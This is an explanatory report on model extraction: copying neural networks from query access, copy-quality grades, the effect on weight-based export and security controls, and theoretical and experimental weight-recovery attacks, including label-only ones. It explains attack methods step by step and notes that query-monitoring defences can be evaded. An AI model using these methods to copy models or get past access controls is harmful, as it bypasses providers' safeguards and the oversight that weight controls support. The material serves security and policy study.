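# Model Extraction from Query Access and Its Effect on Weight-Based Access Controls

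## Model weights, query access and the assumption behind weight controls

Model extraction means making a working copy of a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without ever having access to its weights, the numbers inside the model. Computer security researchers have studied it for about a decade. It matters for policy because governments and companies try to limit the spread of powerful AI by guarding the weights, and a copy built from outputs alone bypasses this protection. How far it does so depends on how good the copy is, and "copy" can mean several quite different things.

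### What weights are and what a query returns

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output. Its architecture is the design and order of those operations, and its weights are the numbers they use. In a new network these numbers are arbitrary and the output is close to meaningless. During training, an algorithm runs large amounts of data through the network, scores the outputs, and adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs improve.

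Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of weights. In a report on protecting them, the US research organisation RAND (2024) put the storage needed for a leading model in the terabytes. Security planning centres on weights partly because a file that large is hard to move unnoticed, whereas an engineer can memorise an architecture. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export rule, gives another reason: basic architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, which may be much easier than training a new set of weights.

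Most customers of commercial AI have query access to a model but never receive its weights. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the customer sends it an input through an API (a programming interface to a hosted service) and receives an output. A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Some interfaces return a few of these probabilities along with the text, and others return only the text.

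The same choice arises with classifiers, which are simpler models that sort inputs into a fixed list of categories. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) ranked what a classifier's interface may reveal, from least to most: the winning label alone (a "hard label"), the label with its confidence score, the scores of the top few categories, all the scores, and the raw logits. A copyist usually learns more from each query when the interface reveals more.

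With query access, the provider stays in control and can log requests, refuse some of them, filter the answers, change the model or close the account. None of these controls apply to someone who holds the weights. They can run the model unmonitored on their own hardware and train it further, perhaps to stop it refusing dangerous requests. They also keep the model after the provider closes their account. RAND estimates that a thief with the weights would need only two more things to abuse a model freely: its architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, and computing power costing less than half a US cent per thousand tokens. The Bureau of Industry and Security added that stolen weights can be sent anywhere in the world instantly.

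A copy made by extraction gives its maker the same freedoms. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks, mentions offline analysis and further training for harmful purposes, neither of which is subject to the original's access controls or usage limits. Extraction therefore gives a customer model weights, though the weights are those of a different model that may be much worse than the original.

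### Four grades of copy

Extracted copies can be worse than the original to different degrees, and Jagielski and colleagues supplied the most useful scale here. The top of the scale is an identical copy, with the same architecture and the same value for every weight. They included it mainly to set it aside, because for many networks no amount of querying can produce it. In a common type of network, a unit computes max(0, w·x + b) from its input x and passes the result on, multiplied by an outgoing weight v. Doubling w and b while halving v leaves the network's output unchanged, as does reordering the units in a layer. Countless sets of weights therefore give the same output for every input, so someone who sees only the outputs cannot tell which set the provider has.

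The highest achievable grade of extraction is functional equivalence, where the copy's output Ô(x) equals the target's output O(x) for every input x. In practice, researchers accept agreement within a stated error on nearly all inputs in a stated set. A functionally equivalent copy falls little short of an identical one, since a network that always behaves like the original is just as useful.

High fidelity is the next level down. Fidelity is the probability that the copy and the target choose the same label for an input drawn from some stated distribution, Pr[Ô(x) = O(x)]. It can vary a good deal with the distribution, so a fidelity figure is of little use without the set of inputs it was measured on. When Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a small classifier of clothing pictures, using the target's own training images, fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test pictures and 60.2% on random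 noise.

The lowest grade is similar task accuracy, measured as the probability that the copy gives the right answer y for an input x, Pr[Ô(x) = y], regardless of the target's output.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between the last two grades. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits has one known fault, which is that it labels a seven with a bar through the stem as a four. On a test of 100 images, including five barred sevens, it labels 95 correctly. Three people then build copies of the classifier.

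| Copy | Behaviour on the 100 images | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads the five barred sevens as fours, like the target | 95% | 100% |
| B | Reads every image correctly | 100% | 95% |
| C | Reads the barred sevens correctly, but takes five fours for nines | 95% | 90% |

Copy A matches the target on all 100 images, including the target's fault. Copy B classifies the images more accurately than A but matches the target less closely. Copy C has the same score as the target yet disagrees with it on ten images, so an equal score is weak evidence of a close copy. A's perfect fidelity on these images does not make it functionally equivalent to the target, because the 100 images are a tiny fraction of those either network could receive.

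The grade of copy someone needs depends on their purpose. Someone looking for inputs that will fool the original, such as a spammer studying a filter, needs fidelity, because the errors they find in the copy must also exist in the original. Someone who only wants the copy to do the same work needs accuracy, and would prefer a copy without the original's errors. Weight controls are mostly meant to stop the second kind of person. A government worried about a model's ability to break into computers has no reason to care whether a rival's copy makes the same mistakes, as long as the copy can break in.

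The lowest grade is also harder to define for language models. Many of their tasks have no single right answer, so "similar accuracy" becomes similar performance on chosen tests, and a copy may do about as well as its target in mathematics but much worse elsewhere.

### The custody assumption

The case for limiting capability by guarding weights has two premises. The first is that a model's capability lies in its weights, since the architecture is useless without them. The second is that an outsider who lacks the weights must pay the full cost of development to get the same capability. If both are true, whoever controls the weights decides who has the capability.

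RAND argues for concentrating on weights because they bring together the computing power, training data and research behind a model, and because reproducing them without stealing them requires all of those inputs again. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The 2025 export rule reflected similar reasoning. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but placed no new restriction on using such models through an API.

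The capability premise needs a qualification that is older than any of these controls. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) remarked that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its particular parameter values. They preferred to think of it as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network with a different architecture could also carry. On that view, many different sets of weights can hold the same capability, so securing one set protects the capability only if outsiders cannot cheaply obtain another. The case for weight controls therefore depends almost entirely on the cost premise.

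Extraction undermines the assumption that a model is expensive to reproduce without its weights. Each answer from a trained model reveals some of what its training produced, and a copier gets this for the price of a query. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that US companies have invested heavily in protecting weights, but that copying from outputs bypasses those defences because it doesn't require the weights. The paper uses "adversarial distillation" to mean doing this at scale, through unauthorised access, on behalf of a foreign adversary or firms under its jurisdiction. CNAS is advocating government action, so its estimate of the damage should be treated with caution, but the argument that copying from outputs bypasses weight protections doesn't depend on that estimate.

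RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights already included two that use a model's answers to queries. "Model extraction" infers the weights themselves from many answers, while "model distillation" trains a new model on those answers. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how feasible extraction was, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. These opinions were gathered by 2024, and most of the experts agreed that there was substantial uncertainty about AI-specific attacks.

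The cost premise can still partly hold after a successful extraction. How far it holds depends on the grade of the copy, discussed above, and on the copy's cost and delay. The cost includes far more than the queries, because a copyist who trains a new model still needs chips, engineers and usually a capable model to start from. If the answers save a tenth of the expense of independent development, securing the weights keeps most of its value, but if they save nine tenths, it keeps very little. The copyist also starts late, because nobody can query a model before its developer gives someone access, and then needs time to collect answers and train on them while the developer works on a successor. A year's delay can be enough if a control is meant to preserve a lead, but not if it is meant to keep a dangerous skill out of circulation, because the skill will be just as dangerous a year later.

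The saving is also hard to observe from outside. CNAS notes that measuring it directly would require training the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the copied material and once without, and that analysts have neither the models nor the data to do this.

### Where the two techniques came from

Both ways of copying predate today's chatbots, and their first results are mainly of historical interest. Distillation began as a way for developers to shrink their own models. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis from the same year as the Hinton paper, credits Hinton and his co-authors with the term and traces the related idea of "model compression" to 2006. Averaging the predictions of many networks gives better results than using one, but takes too much computation to run for large numbers of users. So Hinton and his colleagues trained one small network, the student,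 to imitate a teacher, which was either a large network or a group of networks.

Their main device was to train the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities rather than on its final choice. A teacher that is almost certain an image shows a 2 still gives the other digits tiny probabilities, and the ratios between these show which digits it finds alike. To make them large enough to learn from, the authors divided each logit z by a "temperature" T before converting it into a probability:

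qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With three logits of 5, 2 and 0, the usual temperature of T = 1 gives probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. At T = 5 they become 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19, which makes the order of the two less likely outputs clear. The student trains at the same high temperature and runs at T = 1 after training.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single bias value, which they tuned on the test results, the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the large network gave to that digit when shown images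 of other digits. A model's answers can evidently reveal more than how it classifies the inputs it is given, at least when they include full probabilities.

Hinton's group owned both the teacher and the student model, but distillation does not require this. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, observes that many AI providers forbid distillation in their terms of service because they are concerned about unauthorised copies. Distillation with permission remains a normal engineering practice, and CNAS points out that OpenAI sells tools for it.

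A year later, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined model copying from an outsider's position. Earlier researchers had shown how to learn simple classifiers from their labels, but *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), a paper on defences, credits the 2016 work with first formalising the general problem of copying a model through its prediction API. Cloud companies were then selling predictions by the query, and most of their services returned precise confidence values along with the label.

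For logistic regression, a basic two-way classifier, those values were enough to recover the model. Such a model with d input features has d + 1 parameters, a weight for each feature (together w) and a constant β, and reports the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x+β)). This rearranges to w·x + β = ln(p/(1−p)). The attacker chose x and the service supplied p, so each answer gave one linear equation in the unknown parameters, and d + 1 suitable answers determined them all. Across the data sets tested, this took 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's listed price.

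The cost of copying was also unrelated to the cost of training. It depended on the number of parameters and stayed the same however much data the owner had used. The cost premise therefore failed completely, though only for a very simple kind of model.

Other types of model needed more queries. Copying a neural network with one hidden layer and 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models on the live services of Amazon and BigML, which they had trained in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's. With between 650 and 4,013 queries, they produced copies that matched these models on every input tested. When they assumed an interface that returned only labels, they could still reach over 99% agreement for several types of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

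The largest network-like model in the paper, a single-layer face recogniser, had 412,160 parameters, and 41,216 queries were enough to approximate it closely. Today's language models have billions of parameters in many layers, and customers never see the intermediate results, so the simple equations used in 2016 don't apply to these models.

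## What proofs say about learning a network from its answers

The equations used to extract logistic regression models in 2016 depended on the models' simplicity. Theorists have since tried to establish which larger networks an outsider can learn from queries, and how much time and how many queries that takes as the networks grow. They usually test whether a method is efficient, meaning that its running time and number of queries grow no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the network's size and the desired accuracy. A method can pass this test and still take too long or need too many queries to use, but one whose running time or number of queries doubles with each unit added to the network soon becomes impractical.

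### Why outputs never fix the exact weights

Most of the theorems concern networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes σ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's outputs, and the number can differ from unit to unit. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the outputs either, and a layer of 128 units has more than 10²¹⁵ possible orderings.

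These symmetries barely reduce the number of bits an attacker must recover. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) treat the weights as the secret key of a cipher and count its bits. A network with m parameters of 64 bits each and n units has a key of 64 × m bits, of which 64 × (m − n) remain after removing one free scale per unit. With 100,480 parameters and 128 units, that leaves 6.42 million bits out of 6.43 million. Since the exact weights can't be recovered, proofs about extraction concern recovering a functionally equivalent network, or one that is close to the target on average.

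### Networks with one hidden layer

The simplest networks of interest have one hidden layer, a single layer of units between input and output. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) proved that an attacker can copy any of them efficiently. The attacker must be able to send any list of numbers as an input and see the network's exact numerical output. The work required grows with the number of inputs, the number of units, the size of the weights and biases, and the accuracy wanted. The proof bounds the average squared difference between copy and target, E[(F(x) − F′(x))²], when the inputs x follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. It doesn't bound the difference on every input, so the guarantee is weaker than functional equivalence.

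The method relies on the piecewise linearity of ReLU networks, which Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov also used for practical attacks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). As an attacker varies the input along a straight line, the output forms a series of straight segments, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. For example, suppose a network with a single input computes max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 3x − 6), and the attacker knows that both units have positive weights. The output is flat up to x = 1, rises with slope 1 until x = 2, and then rises with slope 4. The changes in slope, 1 and 3, are the two weights, and together with the positions of the kinks, they give the biases. When a network has many inputs, the attacker makes small changes in each direction around a kink to find the weight vector of the unit responsible.

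This becomes difficult when units nearly cancel. Chen, Klivans and Meka give an example with three units, σ(x − a) + σ(x − a − δ) − σ(2x − 2a − δ), whose output is zero except for a small bump between a and a + δ. An attacker who doesn't know where the bump is needs roughly 1/δ queries to find it. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of queries can recover the weights of every such network. The proof avoids this problem by showing that a much smaller group of units can replace a cluster of nearly identical ones and give almost the same average output. A copy made this way can be very accurate on average and still miss a behaviour that the target shows only on a tiny set of inputs.

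Being able to choose the inputs seems to matter a great deal. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proved, under an assumption from cryptography, that no efficient method can learn these same networks from random examples if the answers contain a little random noise. The comparison is imperfect because the 2021 algorithm receives answers without noise, but it suggests that a service reveals more about its network by letting customers send any input than by only publishing a sample of its answers.

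### Attention layers

Language models use the Transformer architecture, whose characteristic component is the attention head. A head receives a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector of d numbers, and computes a weighted average of those vectors. A matrix W sets each token's share of the average according to how well the token matches the last one, and a vector v converts the average into an output.

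A single head is easy to copy. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-step method. In the first step, the attacker sends one token per query. That token's share is 100%, so the output depends only on v, and d queries reveal v. In the second step, the attacker sends two tokens per query. The first token's share is 1/(1 + e^−s), where s depends linearly on W. This is the logistic formula from the 2016 attack, and the attacker inverts it in the same way to get one linear equation per query, using d² queries. The total, d + d², equals the number of parameters in W and v.

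Real Transformers run many heads in parallel and add up the results. If two heads have the same W, the output depends only on the sum of their v vectors, so no query can reveal how that sum divides between them. Bhattamishra and colleagues concluded that the parameters of multi-head attention cannot be recovered in general. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, showed that ambiguities of this kind are the only obstacle. Their method treats heads with the same W as one head, drops any that cancel out, and recovers the rest in an arbitrary order.

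The attacker sends one altered token followed by m copies of another. The altered token's share in each head is r/(m + r), where r is specific to that head, so the token's influence fades at different rates across heads as m grows. The attacker can separate the contributions of H heads using answers for 2H values of m, then use further queries to find which contributions belong to the same head. The procedure takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. For eight heads and d = 64, that is 131,057 queries for 33,280 parameters, or about four per parameter.

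These results fall far short of an attack on a commercial chatbot. The attacker in the proofs may submit any vector as a token, whereas a customer can only send text, which the model converts into vectors that the customer never sees. The attacker reads the output of a single attention layer directly, while a language model passes it through many more layers. The exact recovery theorems also assume unlimited numerical precision. Both papers extend their results to slightly inaccurate answers, but Kim and Kim found that the resulting error depends on the target, and no single bound covers all models. They also recover a functionally equivalent one-layer Transformer with a ReLU network after the attention heads, but only under further conditions.

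### Language models as probability distributions

Other theorists ignore the architecture and treat a language model as a probability distribution over texts. The attacker then tries to build any system that produces the same texts with nearly the same probabilities, which is closer to what someone copying a model usually wants.

Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, proved that a language model can be learned from its answers if it has low rank. Rank is defined using a table with a column for every possible opening of a text, a row for every possible continuation, and the probability of that continuation in each cell. The model has rank S if every column is a combination of the same S columns. S numbers are then enough to summarise everything about the opening that affects what comes next. Hidden Markov models, an early type of language model in which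 the text depends on a hidden state that changes at each step, have a rank no higher than their number of states.

The attacker submits an opening and receives one randomly drawn continuation without any probabilities, much like using an ordinary text-only API. The number of queries needed grows as a fixed power of the rank, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and 1/η, where η is the allowed error. The error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the copy and the target assign to any set of texts. Once built, the copy can generate unlimited text without further queries.

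A copy can store S representative openings and express every other opening as a combination of them, updating the combination after each token. Small errors in these updates can grow exponentially with the length of the text, so Liu and Moitra added a correction at every step that projects the current estimate back onto a suitable set of distributions. This correction adds computation each time the copy generates text, and the copy's internal structure is nothing like the original model's.

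Liu and Moitra describe their setting as simplified, and nobody has shown that modern language models have low rank in their sense, but there is evidence for a related property. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built similar tables from logits instead of probabilities and found that low-rank tables approximate them well for a wide range of modern models. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

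*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), by the same three authors, proves that an attacker who can request logits can efficiently learn any model for which the approximation is good enough. The proof requires the error of the best rank-d approximation to fall as 1/d^C for some large constant C, and real models don't yet meet that condition. In their measurements of OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, the error fell as roughly 1/d^0.1, so halving it takes a rank about 1,000 times as high.

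A simplified version of the algorithm produced readable text after learning from a very small model trained on children's stories, although one sample described a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". The paper presents the theorem as the first complete learning guarantee for a plausible abstraction of modern language models. That seems fair, but the gap between the two exponents is too large for the theorem to predict what an attack on a commercial model would cost.

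### Deeper networks and cryptographic hardness

*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient method can copy every ReLU network above a certain fixed depth, even if the attacker chooses the queries and receives exact answers. The proof requires one of two assumptions that cryptographers already rely on, decisional Diffie–Hellman or Learning with Errors.

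The proof uses a network that computes a pseudorandom function, which is a formula with a secret key whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, even someone who can choose the inputs and has a great deal of computing time. Under the Diffie–Hellman assumption, a ReLU network with four hidden layers can compute such a function on strings of zeros and ones. Two more layers extend it to inputs made of ordinary numbers. If an attacker could copy the resulting six-layer network from its answers, the copy could be used to predict the pseudorandom function's outputs, which contradicts the assumption. The Learning with Errors assumption gives the same conclusion for networks of some fixed but unspecified depth.

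The theorem rules out learning a copy of any form, not just recovering the weights, even if the copy only has to be modestly accurate. The copy would need an average squared error of at most 1/16, while always answering one half for a function with outputs of 0 and 1 already gives an error of 1/4.

The paper's title refers to a separate result that, under another cryptographic assumption, networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn from random examples. With chosen queries, copying a network with one hidden layer is always efficient, but the paper leaves open whether this holds for depths between one hidden layer and the point where its proof begins to apply. Chen, Klivans and Meka mention an algorithm by Daniely and Granot that handles two hidden layers, but only if the weights avoid certain awkward arrangements.

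Commercial language models have far more than six layers, so it would be unreasonable to expect an efficient method that is guaranteed to copy every network of their depth. That doesn't show that any particular model is safe, because hardness theorems describe the worst case, which here is a network designed to contain a cipher. Developers train networks to be useful, and no part of that training is meant to hide the weights from someone who studies the outputs. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov argued that it would be very surprising if such networks resisted attack, given that cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that do.

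Another reason to doubt that the worst case is typical is that a trained network's abilities have already been learned once, in feasible time and from a finite set of examples. Copying them could still be harder, because the developer may have had better data than queries can supply. The network's behaviour on strange inputs may also depend on accidents of training that nobody could reproduce, but a copyist who wants only the abilities can ignore those inputs. Nobody has proved whether trained networks in general are easy or hard to copy.

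### Defences that only watch the queries

If an attacker learns much less from random examples than from chosen queries, a provider might hope to spot and block customers whose queries look chosen for extraction. Karchmer studied this idea in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). Karchmer calls a defence observational if it tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a customer's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and stops them from copying the model. A defence with both properties would provably protect any model that is hard to learn from random examples.

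Karchmer proved that, for some models, no efficient defence can both serve honest customers and prevent extraction. His theorem covers models that can be computed by a decision tree of moderate size, which reaches an answer through a series of simple tests. It assumes that a standard problem, finding a hidden pattern in binary data when some of the values are wrong, takes nearly exponential time. If so, an attacker can disguise its queries so well that any efficient defence that accepts honest customers' queries will also accept the attacker's. The attacker doesn't need to know how the defence works or adapt to its responses.

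Cryptographic hardness helps the attacker here but protects the model in the theorem about deep networks. The result rules out a general guarantee based on query monitoring alone, but its scope is narrow. Decision trees are much simpler than language models, and real attackers may disguise their queries far less well than the attackers in the proof. The result also doesn't cover defences that do more than observe queries, such as altering the answers, limiting their number or checking who the customer is.

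### Counting the bits in the answers

The amount of information in the answers also limits extraction, separately from computing time. If the answers carry fewer bits than the weights, no attacker can determine every bit of the weights from them. The following count uses round numbers and is only an illustration.

Suppose a model has a trillion 16-bit weights, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and someone trying to copy it collects 400 billion tokens of output, which matches one estimate for a reported campaign. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, and only if every token is equally likely. The collection then holds at most about 6.6 × 10¹² bits, or 41% of the weights' total. Real text is far more predictable, and at an assumed one bit per token, the collection holds 4 × 10¹¹ bits, or 2.5%.

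On these figures, nobody could reconstruct the exact weights from the text alone. This conclusion is fragile, because if the model still works acceptably with its weights rounded to 4 bits, the attacker needs only 4 × 10¹² bits. That is below the upper limit for the collected text, though still ten times the lower figure. An interface that returns logits changes the count even more. A full set of 100,000 scores at 16 bits each is 1.6 million bits, so ten million such answers would contain as many bits as the original weights. They would carry less new information, because the scores are far from independent, as the low-rank experiments show.

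A copy can be useful without reproducing the original weights. Many of the bits in a trained model record the random numbers it started with, the order of its training data, and facts that the copyist's model already contains. A copyist who starts from a capable model has to extract only what that model lacks, and no one knows how many bits that takes.

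## Experiments that recover weights through queries

Proofs have not established how hard it is to copy the networks that developers train in practice, so researchers have attacked trained networks directly. They have recovered nearly all the weights of some small networks, but only one layer of commercial language models.

According to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), Fefferman had already proved in 1994 that the outputs of a network of sigmoid units, which have a smooth S-shaped response, determine its architecture and weights apart from trivial rearrangements. The proof didn't make those weights practical to compute.

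### How kinks reveal weights

Most of the later work builds on the attack that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov published in 2020. It works out a ReLU network's weights from the output kinks described earlier. They call the attack differential, after a method of breaking ciphers that compares the encryptions of slightly different messages.

Suppose a provider hosts the network f(x) = 2·max(0, 3x − 6) + 1. The attacker knows that it has one input and one ReLU, but not the numbers 2, 3, −6 and 1. Inputs of 0 and 1 both return 1, so the output is flat there. Inputs of 3 and 4 return 7 and 13, which lie on the line 6x − 11, so the slope has risen from 0 to 6. Because the network has only one ReLU, its only kink must be where this line meets the flat segment, at x = 2. A query at x = 2 returns 1, which confirms this.

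The attacker can now write down a copy, 6·max(0, x − 2) + 1. Its numbers differ from the provider's, but it is the same function, because max(0, 3x − 6) equals 3·max(0, x − 2).

When a network has many inputs, the attacker measures how much the slope along each input changes at the kink. If a unit computes max(0, 3x + y − 6) and passes the result on with a weight of 2, crossing its kink changes the slope by 6 in the x direction and by 2 in the y direction. The ratio of 3 to 1 gives the unit's weights up to a common factor. Other units that stay on the same side of their own kinks add the same amount to the slope before and after the crossing, so subtracting one slope from the other removes their contribution.

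To find kinks, the attacker picks a random straight line through the input space and compares the model's slopes at two points on it. If the slopes differ, the attacker predicts where a single kink between the points would be, as in the example, and checks the prediction with a query. If the prediction is wrong, the stretch between the points contains several kinks, so the attacker splits it and tries each part.

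The slope change leaves the sign of the unit's weights ambiguous. The functions 6·max(0, x − 2) and 6·max(0, 2 − x) both have a kink at 2 where the slope rises by 6, but the first unit is active to the right of the kink and the second to the left. In the example, the flat segment shows which is correct. In a larger network, other active units give the output a slope on both sides, so the attacker has to work out the sign of each unit's weights separately.

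The signs of the units' weights are easy to find if the network has one hidden layer with no more units than inputs. The attacker can then usually compute one input that slightly raises a unit's value and another that slightly lowers it, without changing the other units' values. Only the input that switches the unit on changes the output. This generally doesn't work for wider layers, so Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs in the layer. A layer of 20 units has about a million combinations, and a layer of 256 has about 10⁷⁷.

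### Measuring the copy

To state how good their copies were, the authors defined (ε, δ)-functional equivalence. A target f and a copy g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr[|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from S.

Here ε is the largest difference between outputs that counts as agreement, and δ is the share of inputs on which the difference may be larger. A copy whose output is within 0.001 of the target's on 99% of inputs is (0.001, 0.01)-functionally equivalent to it. If δ is zero, the bound holds for every input in S. Nobody can check every input by querying, so the paper compares the copied weights with the real ones and calculates how large the resulting error could become. For some very small networks, it also solves for the worst case directly.

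Their largest target, a network that read handwritten digits, had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units, and 100,480 parameters. With about three million queries and less than an hour of computing, they produced a copy whose output stayed within 4 × 10⁻⁸ of the target's across the tested range. The earlier attack by Jagielski's group used 1.2 million queries on a network of this design and left a worst-case error above 30. For this network, extraction therefore came close to the highest achievable grade of copy, at about 30 queries per parameter.

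### Deeper networks

Once attackers have the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and attack the second layer in much the same way. This is harder because kinks from every layer appear mixed together. Carlini and colleagues sorted them by running the first-layer calculation on each kink. Kinks from the same first-layer unit all give the same weights, while those from deeper units give results that don't match.

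About half the units in a layer are off for a typical input, and a measurement at that input gives no information about the weights leading out of those units. The attacker therefore has to combine several partial measurements of each unit in the next layer. Errors also grow with depth. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could ruin the recovery of the third. Refining each layer's weights before moving on to the next addressed this problem and allowed the extraction of networks with up to three hidden layers.

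Searching through all combinations of signs was still infeasible for wide layers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2024) replaced this search with methods that run in polynomial time. In one of these, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the attacker makes small changes to an input, calculates the resulting changes at the layer under attack, and records how the output changes. Solving the resulting equations gives each unit's influence on the output. A unit with no influence must be off at that input, which determines its sign.

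Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported success on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units each, about 1.2 million parameters, which sorted small colour photographs into ten categories. Their experiment started from the absolute values of the weights, assuming the 2020 method had already found them. When Foerster and colleagues (2024) tested both steps, this assumption failed. Recovering the absolute values was the bottleneck, and it stopped working after the third layer.

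Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two faults in the method. In deeper layers, the equations for a unit's weights often contained too little independent information, so solving them gave wrong answers. The method could also mistake kinks from later layers for kinks in the layer under attack. The team collected measurements from more inputs to fix the first fault and filtered out the misleading kinks to fix the second. They also found that the 2024 method for recovering signs got 15 signs wrong on the 256-unit network when the number of measurements was capped. Their own combination of methods got every sign right, though they too supplied the correct weights of all preceding layers for that test.

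Without any such help, they extracted two networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each. They describe this as the first complete extraction to run in polynomial time. One network classified handwritten digits and had about 6,800 parameters, while the other classified colour photographs and had about 25,000. On a desktop processor, the attack took just under two hours for the first network and about twenty hours for the second.

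The share of weights recovered can overstate how reliable a copy is. The attack found at least 99.6% of the weights that could affect the output in each network, yet the copies were reliable on only about three quarters of the input space. Most of the weights are in the first layer, which the attack recovered completely, but a single missing weight in a later layer can affect many inputs. The attack could not measure one weight in the digit network that affected the output on 11% of inputs, because every kink that could have revealed it lay in a region where one of the two units it connects was off.

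The researchers measured the three-quarters figure over inputs whose values could each range from −1,000 to 1,000. Nearly all such inputs are meaningless as pictures, so the figure doesn't show how often the copy would be right about real images.

The two attacks used roughly 300 million and 930 million queries, or about 40,000 per parameter. The 2020 attack needed about 30 per parameter for a single hidden layer with far more weights, which suggests that adding layers increases the number of queries much more than adding weights to the first layer does. The full attack failed at the seventh layer of a third target, which had eight layers of sixteen units each, because rounding errors had grown too large for the attacker to determine the signs.

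### Attacks that see only a label

All the attacks described so far use the network's raw numerical output. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues said that returning only a label would easily defeat their attack, and several other teams also regarded such hard labels as a defence against functionally equivalent extraction. Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that this defence can fail.

Researchers have studied classifiers with two categories, where the label reveals only whether f(x) is greater than zero. Labels would not help an attacker recover the weights of the network in the worked example, because its output is always at least 1 and the label never changes. If a network's output does cross zero, the attacker can take two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halve the distance between them to find a point on the boundary. Near that point, the network behaves like a linear function,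 so the boundary is flat. By finding more boundary points nearby, the attacker can measure how the boundary tilts in each direction, which gives the combined effect of the active units' weights up to an unknown scale factor.

A network with n hidden units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of units switched on and off, and each can give the boundary a different tilt. Chen and colleagues proved that n + 1 suitable combinations are enough to calculate every weight. A copy built with these weights has a raw output that is a constant multiple of the target's, so the two always choose the same label. Because the attacker can't see which units are on at a given point, they have to collect many boundary points and try different arrangements of them until one produces a consistent network.

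The number of queries grows roughly as

d₀ × 2ⁿ × log₂(1/ϵ),

where d₀ is the number of inputs and ϵ is the precision with which the attacker locates the boundary. Computing time grows even faster, as n × 2^(n² + n + k) for k hidden layers. By that formula, four units in one layer take about 8 million steps, and ten units in two layers take about 5 × 10³⁴.

The experiments were correspondingly small. The paper reports extracting a network of about 100,000 parameters, but that network had random weights and only four hidden units, with 25,120 inputs. The other targets had two hidden units each and were trained to distinguish two digits or two kinds of photographed object, with accuracies between 69% and 95%. The copies were close to exact, with worst-case errors of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ or less at the finer search precision.

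A faster method followed within weeks. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) claims the first hard-label attack in which both queries and computing time grow polynomially. It also describes the query count of Chen and colleagues' earlier attack as polynomial, although their formula contains the factor 2ⁿ.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim that hard-label extraction is polynomial for deep networks. A single unit that is on for almost every input can halt the attack unless the attacker recovers its weights, and ignoring it leaves a significant error in the copy. The attacker could recover the weights by finding an input that switches the unit off, but they found that this becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They propose a method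 called cross-layer extraction to get around this problem.

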